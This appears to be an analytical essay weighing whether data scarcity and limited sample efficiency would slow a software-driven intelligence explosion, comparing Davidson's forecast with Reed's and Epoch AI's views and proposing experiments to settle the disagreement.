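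Suppose, in Davidson's example, that the first step beyond human level would take 4 months and the next would take 1. If data problems make every step take 50 percent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

In general, if each step takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, a constant handicap multiplies all the times and leaves q alone. If the handicap itself grows by a factor g at each step, the ratio becomes gq, and progress accelerates only while

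$$gq < 1.$$

In Davidson's example, q is 1/4, so the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. If q were 0.8, the handicap would only have to grow by 25 percent at every step.

His conclusion therefore holds if the explosion would otherwise be very fast, but could easily fail if it would be only slightly faster than steady progress. He has no measurement of either number. The handicap could grow as each new technique makes human writing more outdated. It could also disappear, because an AI that learned well from its own material could read everything about a new technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once.

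Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than the result of a model. He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI first has to match human researchers.

### Less computation without less data

The evidence doesn't fully support Davidson's reply about exponential data growth. Estimates of software progress measure savings in computation, not data, and the switch to Chinchilla's allocation saved computation by using more tokens. Davidson says it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

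His conclusion that an explosion doesn't require an exponentially growing corpus still holds, but for a different reason. With hardware nearly fixed and C = 6ND, a training run can't use vastly more tokens unless the model becomes vastly smaller. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger problem for the forecast. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, better recipes and better data together cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, while better recipes alone cut it by a factor of 1.24. On a logarithmic scale, recipes alone account for slightly less than half the rate. If data stopped improving and that ratio held for frontier models, the same progress would take about twice as long.

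Data needs could also affect whether progress accelerates. Epoch AI explains that the usual models depend on a number r, the returns to software research. When researchers double their total effort to date, the efficiency of AI software rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is above 1, the improved AI supplies extra research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the feedback loop dies out. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

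Davidson accepts that r would halve if algorithmic progress slowed to half speed once training budgets stopped growing, and that this "computation bottleneck" could well prevent an explosion. But he treats the loss of human demonstrations as a one-time slowdown that leaves r unchanged. That is correct if human data made all research more productive by a constant factor. If steady improvement in human data instead produced half of the past gains, estimates of r based on those gains are twice as high as they should be for an AI without that improvement. An estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7, and there would be no explosion.

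No published measurement settles which description is right. Davidson points out that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best human experts. He finds it plausible that software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, and if so, the effect is probably small.

In the Epoch AI review, Ho is more sceptical overall than Davidson. Faster software progress than earlier models assumed raises r, while dependence on growing training budgets lowers it. Ho came to think an explosion was less likely than he had before, and he gives roughly a 15 percent chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year. He adds that better data might allow progress without the computation bottleneck, for instance if AI systems could build better practice environments.

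### From digital tasks to real jobs

Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it for physics. A learning algorithm developed on code and mathematics should likewise be able to learn accounting.

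He suggests several approaches that might produce such a learner, including better training from scratch, synthetic data and entirely new designs. He is most hopeful about in-context learning, but thinks the model would need a memory that stores its own internal representations instead of words.

His examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new field once it has that field's data, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each game and played millions of times. Google's first image transformer, in 2020, did slightly worse than older networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, and outperformed them only when trained on much larger collections.

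DreamerV3 is better evidence for Davidson. With one set of settings, it matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, although these were games and simulations. Dorner, however, warns that tuned settings often fail to transfer. People remain the best proof that one learner can be efficient in many fields, but evolution could test its designs in the real world.

The main opposing case is Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), published four months before Davidson's essay. Reed argues that sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist, because any multiple of zero is still zero. For most jobs, he says, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is an exception because the text itself is the work.

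Reed also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell whether a new learner was any good. They would have to rely on benchmarks, and he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulator can reveal what customers will pay for a new product, because they haven't decided yet.

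As a partial answer, Davidson proposes developing a learner on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft* or old government software, and including a few real jobs. AI companies can also test it in their own workplace. These tests would probably show if a learner worked only on code, but they wouldn't replace feedback from patients or customers.

Davidson expects AI to collect records of each job after the intelligence explosion. This is compatible with Reed's point about zero data, which rules out an AI that is already skilled at every job when it is first deployed. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long collecting those records would take.

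### Four months of recordings

Davidson's 1,000 volunteers per job would produce 333 years of recorded experience in four months, which is plenty if a learner needs only as much experience as a person. But no single recording would be longer than four months. That may be too short to cover both an accountant's busy season and the quiet one, and a manager may learn only after two years that she hired the wrong person. The recordings would include the beginnings of some projects and the ends of others, but a single recording would rarely show both an early decision and its result.

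Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both views and includes Reed's reply to such schemes. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, AI would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and developers would have to learn how to use the new kind of data. He expects delays like these to add several years.

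Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that a shortage of experts already holds back his work. His company trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, and few people are good enough at these attacks to design the tasks. He warned that building environments too fast would "just produce slop". However, his experience is with today's models, while Davidson assumes one that learns much better.

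Businesses may also refuse to share their records, even if everyone would gain from a deal. In Davidson's example, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the missing data. The other two are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earn now, so no pair wants to sell first. And if all three agreed to take $3 each, any one of them could get $4 by backing out.

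Davidson still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because companies that didn't adopt it would fall behind rivals that did. This guess seems less secure than his argument about acceleration, because it depends on AI learning efficiently, companies being willing to use it, and jobs having important results that appear within months.

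### AI research as a data-poor field

Before any of this can happen, AI has to become good at AI research, which requires some skills with plenty of data and others with very little. Public code is abundant, and programs can check much of it. Davidson says there is far less data on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Reed, writing in Transformer, says data is also scarce for coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of what people know about these skills has never been written down.

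Even complete records of research decisions would be hard to learn from. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each make ten important choices a year. After five years it has records of 50,000 choices, but they mostly show how the chosen projects turned out, not what the rejected ones would have achieved. Testing the rejected projects takes computation, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small training runs and then fail in large ones.

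AI companies have advantages that a hospital or law firm lacks. They own the workplace, can record their staff and study every failure, and have experts in the same building who could build practice tasks.

How much data automated AI researchers would need depends on how well practice on one research task carries over to others. Davidson thinks what models learn through reinforcement learning still generalises fairly weakly. If that continues, a company may have to create practice material for most parts of AI research, which is a large and varied job. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing paradigms, and Davidson's efficient learner might require a new paradigm.

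One reader of Davidson's essay suggested that an intelligence explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people, because the best research directions keep changing and researchers have to update their judgement from a few recent results. The essay contains a partial answer: people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, and an AI working alone could make up for poor judgement by testing constantly and thinking for a very long time.

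This makes an explosion possible without human-level sample efficiency but also limits its speed. If judgement is 10 percent of the work and stays at human speed, making the other 90 percent instantaneous speeds up research at most tenfold.

### Who gains when less data is needed

Tucker and colleagues found that better sample efficiency only partly helps small companies catch up with large ones. A company with few records could build products it previously lacked the data for, but a company with many records would also get better performance and might earn more from the improvement. A recommendation system that raises customers' activity by 5 percent is worth far more to a business with a billion customers than to one with a thousand.

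Some markets reward only the best product. If everyone gets the same better algorithm, the company with the most data stays ahead. Other products, such as self-driving cars, are useless below some level of reliability, and a better algorithm might bring only the largest companies up to that level.

Small gains near perfection can also be very valuable. A system with success rate p completes on average

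$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

tasks before its first error. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this from 99 tasks to 999.

Tucker and colleagues leave open whether better learners would make additional data more or less valuable. A method that works like adding a fixed amount of data makes each further record less valuable. They say a method that makes every record count a times as much makes each further record more valuable, but this isn't true in general. When the error above the floor is proportional to 1/D^β, where D is the amount of data, as in the Chinchilla law, such a method changes the benefit of one more record by a factor of a^(−β). With the refitted β of 0.366, a learner that gets ten times as much from every record gains 43 percent as much from one more record as the original learner would.

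The price of data could rise even if models need less of it, because fields that once had too little data would become worth entering. Reed thinks owners of industrial and scientific records have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get such data.

Much of Tucker and colleagues' analysis assumes that everyone can use the same algorithms. In Davidson's scenario, one AI company might have the efficient learner to itself for a while. It could then enter many data-poor fields before anyone else, and owners of records in those fields would have only one serious buyer.

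Sample-efficient learning also brings safety risks and benefits. A developer who reaches a good score with a small dataset may never see the rare cases on which the system fails. Criminals also need less material to imitate someone, and by 2020 one system could already do so from 32 video frames. But human feedback is among the most expensive kinds of data, so methods that use it to keep AI systems safe would become more practical if they needed less of it.

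### Observations that would separate the positions

The most useful measurement would be the number of expert-written tasks and demonstrations that each new generation of models needs to reach a fixed level of reliability in an unfamiliar job. If that number fell steeply across many jobs, Davidson's forecast would become more plausible and Millidge's reason for longer timelines would weaken. If it stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, Patel's view that progress comes from adding data would fit better. AI companies could already compile this measurement from their purchasing and training records.

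Davidson's claim about transfer is also testable now. Researchers could develop a learning method on code and mathematics, freeze it, and count how many examples it needs in accounting software, laboratory planning and robot control. To support the claim, the method would have to need fewer examples in all three areas than ordinary training of the same model does. A method that reduced the number only in code would support the sceptics.

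Researchers could separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms by repeating Patel and Han's grid of recipes and corpora with much larger models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more generally for settling such questions by experiment. A commenter there would rather study the real tasks that AI has to automate, and directly track data efficiency, generalisation and the supply of human examples. The grid would help estimate r, while the task studies would show where a shortage of data stops automation.

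Comparing benchmark scores with acceptance by customers, patients or software maintainers would help test Reed's argument. If AI does more of the research and scores rise but acceptance doesn't, he is probably right that progress inside a data centre doesn't carry over to the economy. If data-poor fields stay two years behind programming, that would count against him.

Byrnes and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagree about how much computation sample-efficient learning needs. Byrnes imagines a driving test that could settle the question, with 30 hours of practice after years of general experience. Success on a single graphics card would support Byrnes, while success only with a very large model and long simulated practice would support the post. Repeated failure at every scale would strengthen Bouchard's case that the missing idea is hard to find.
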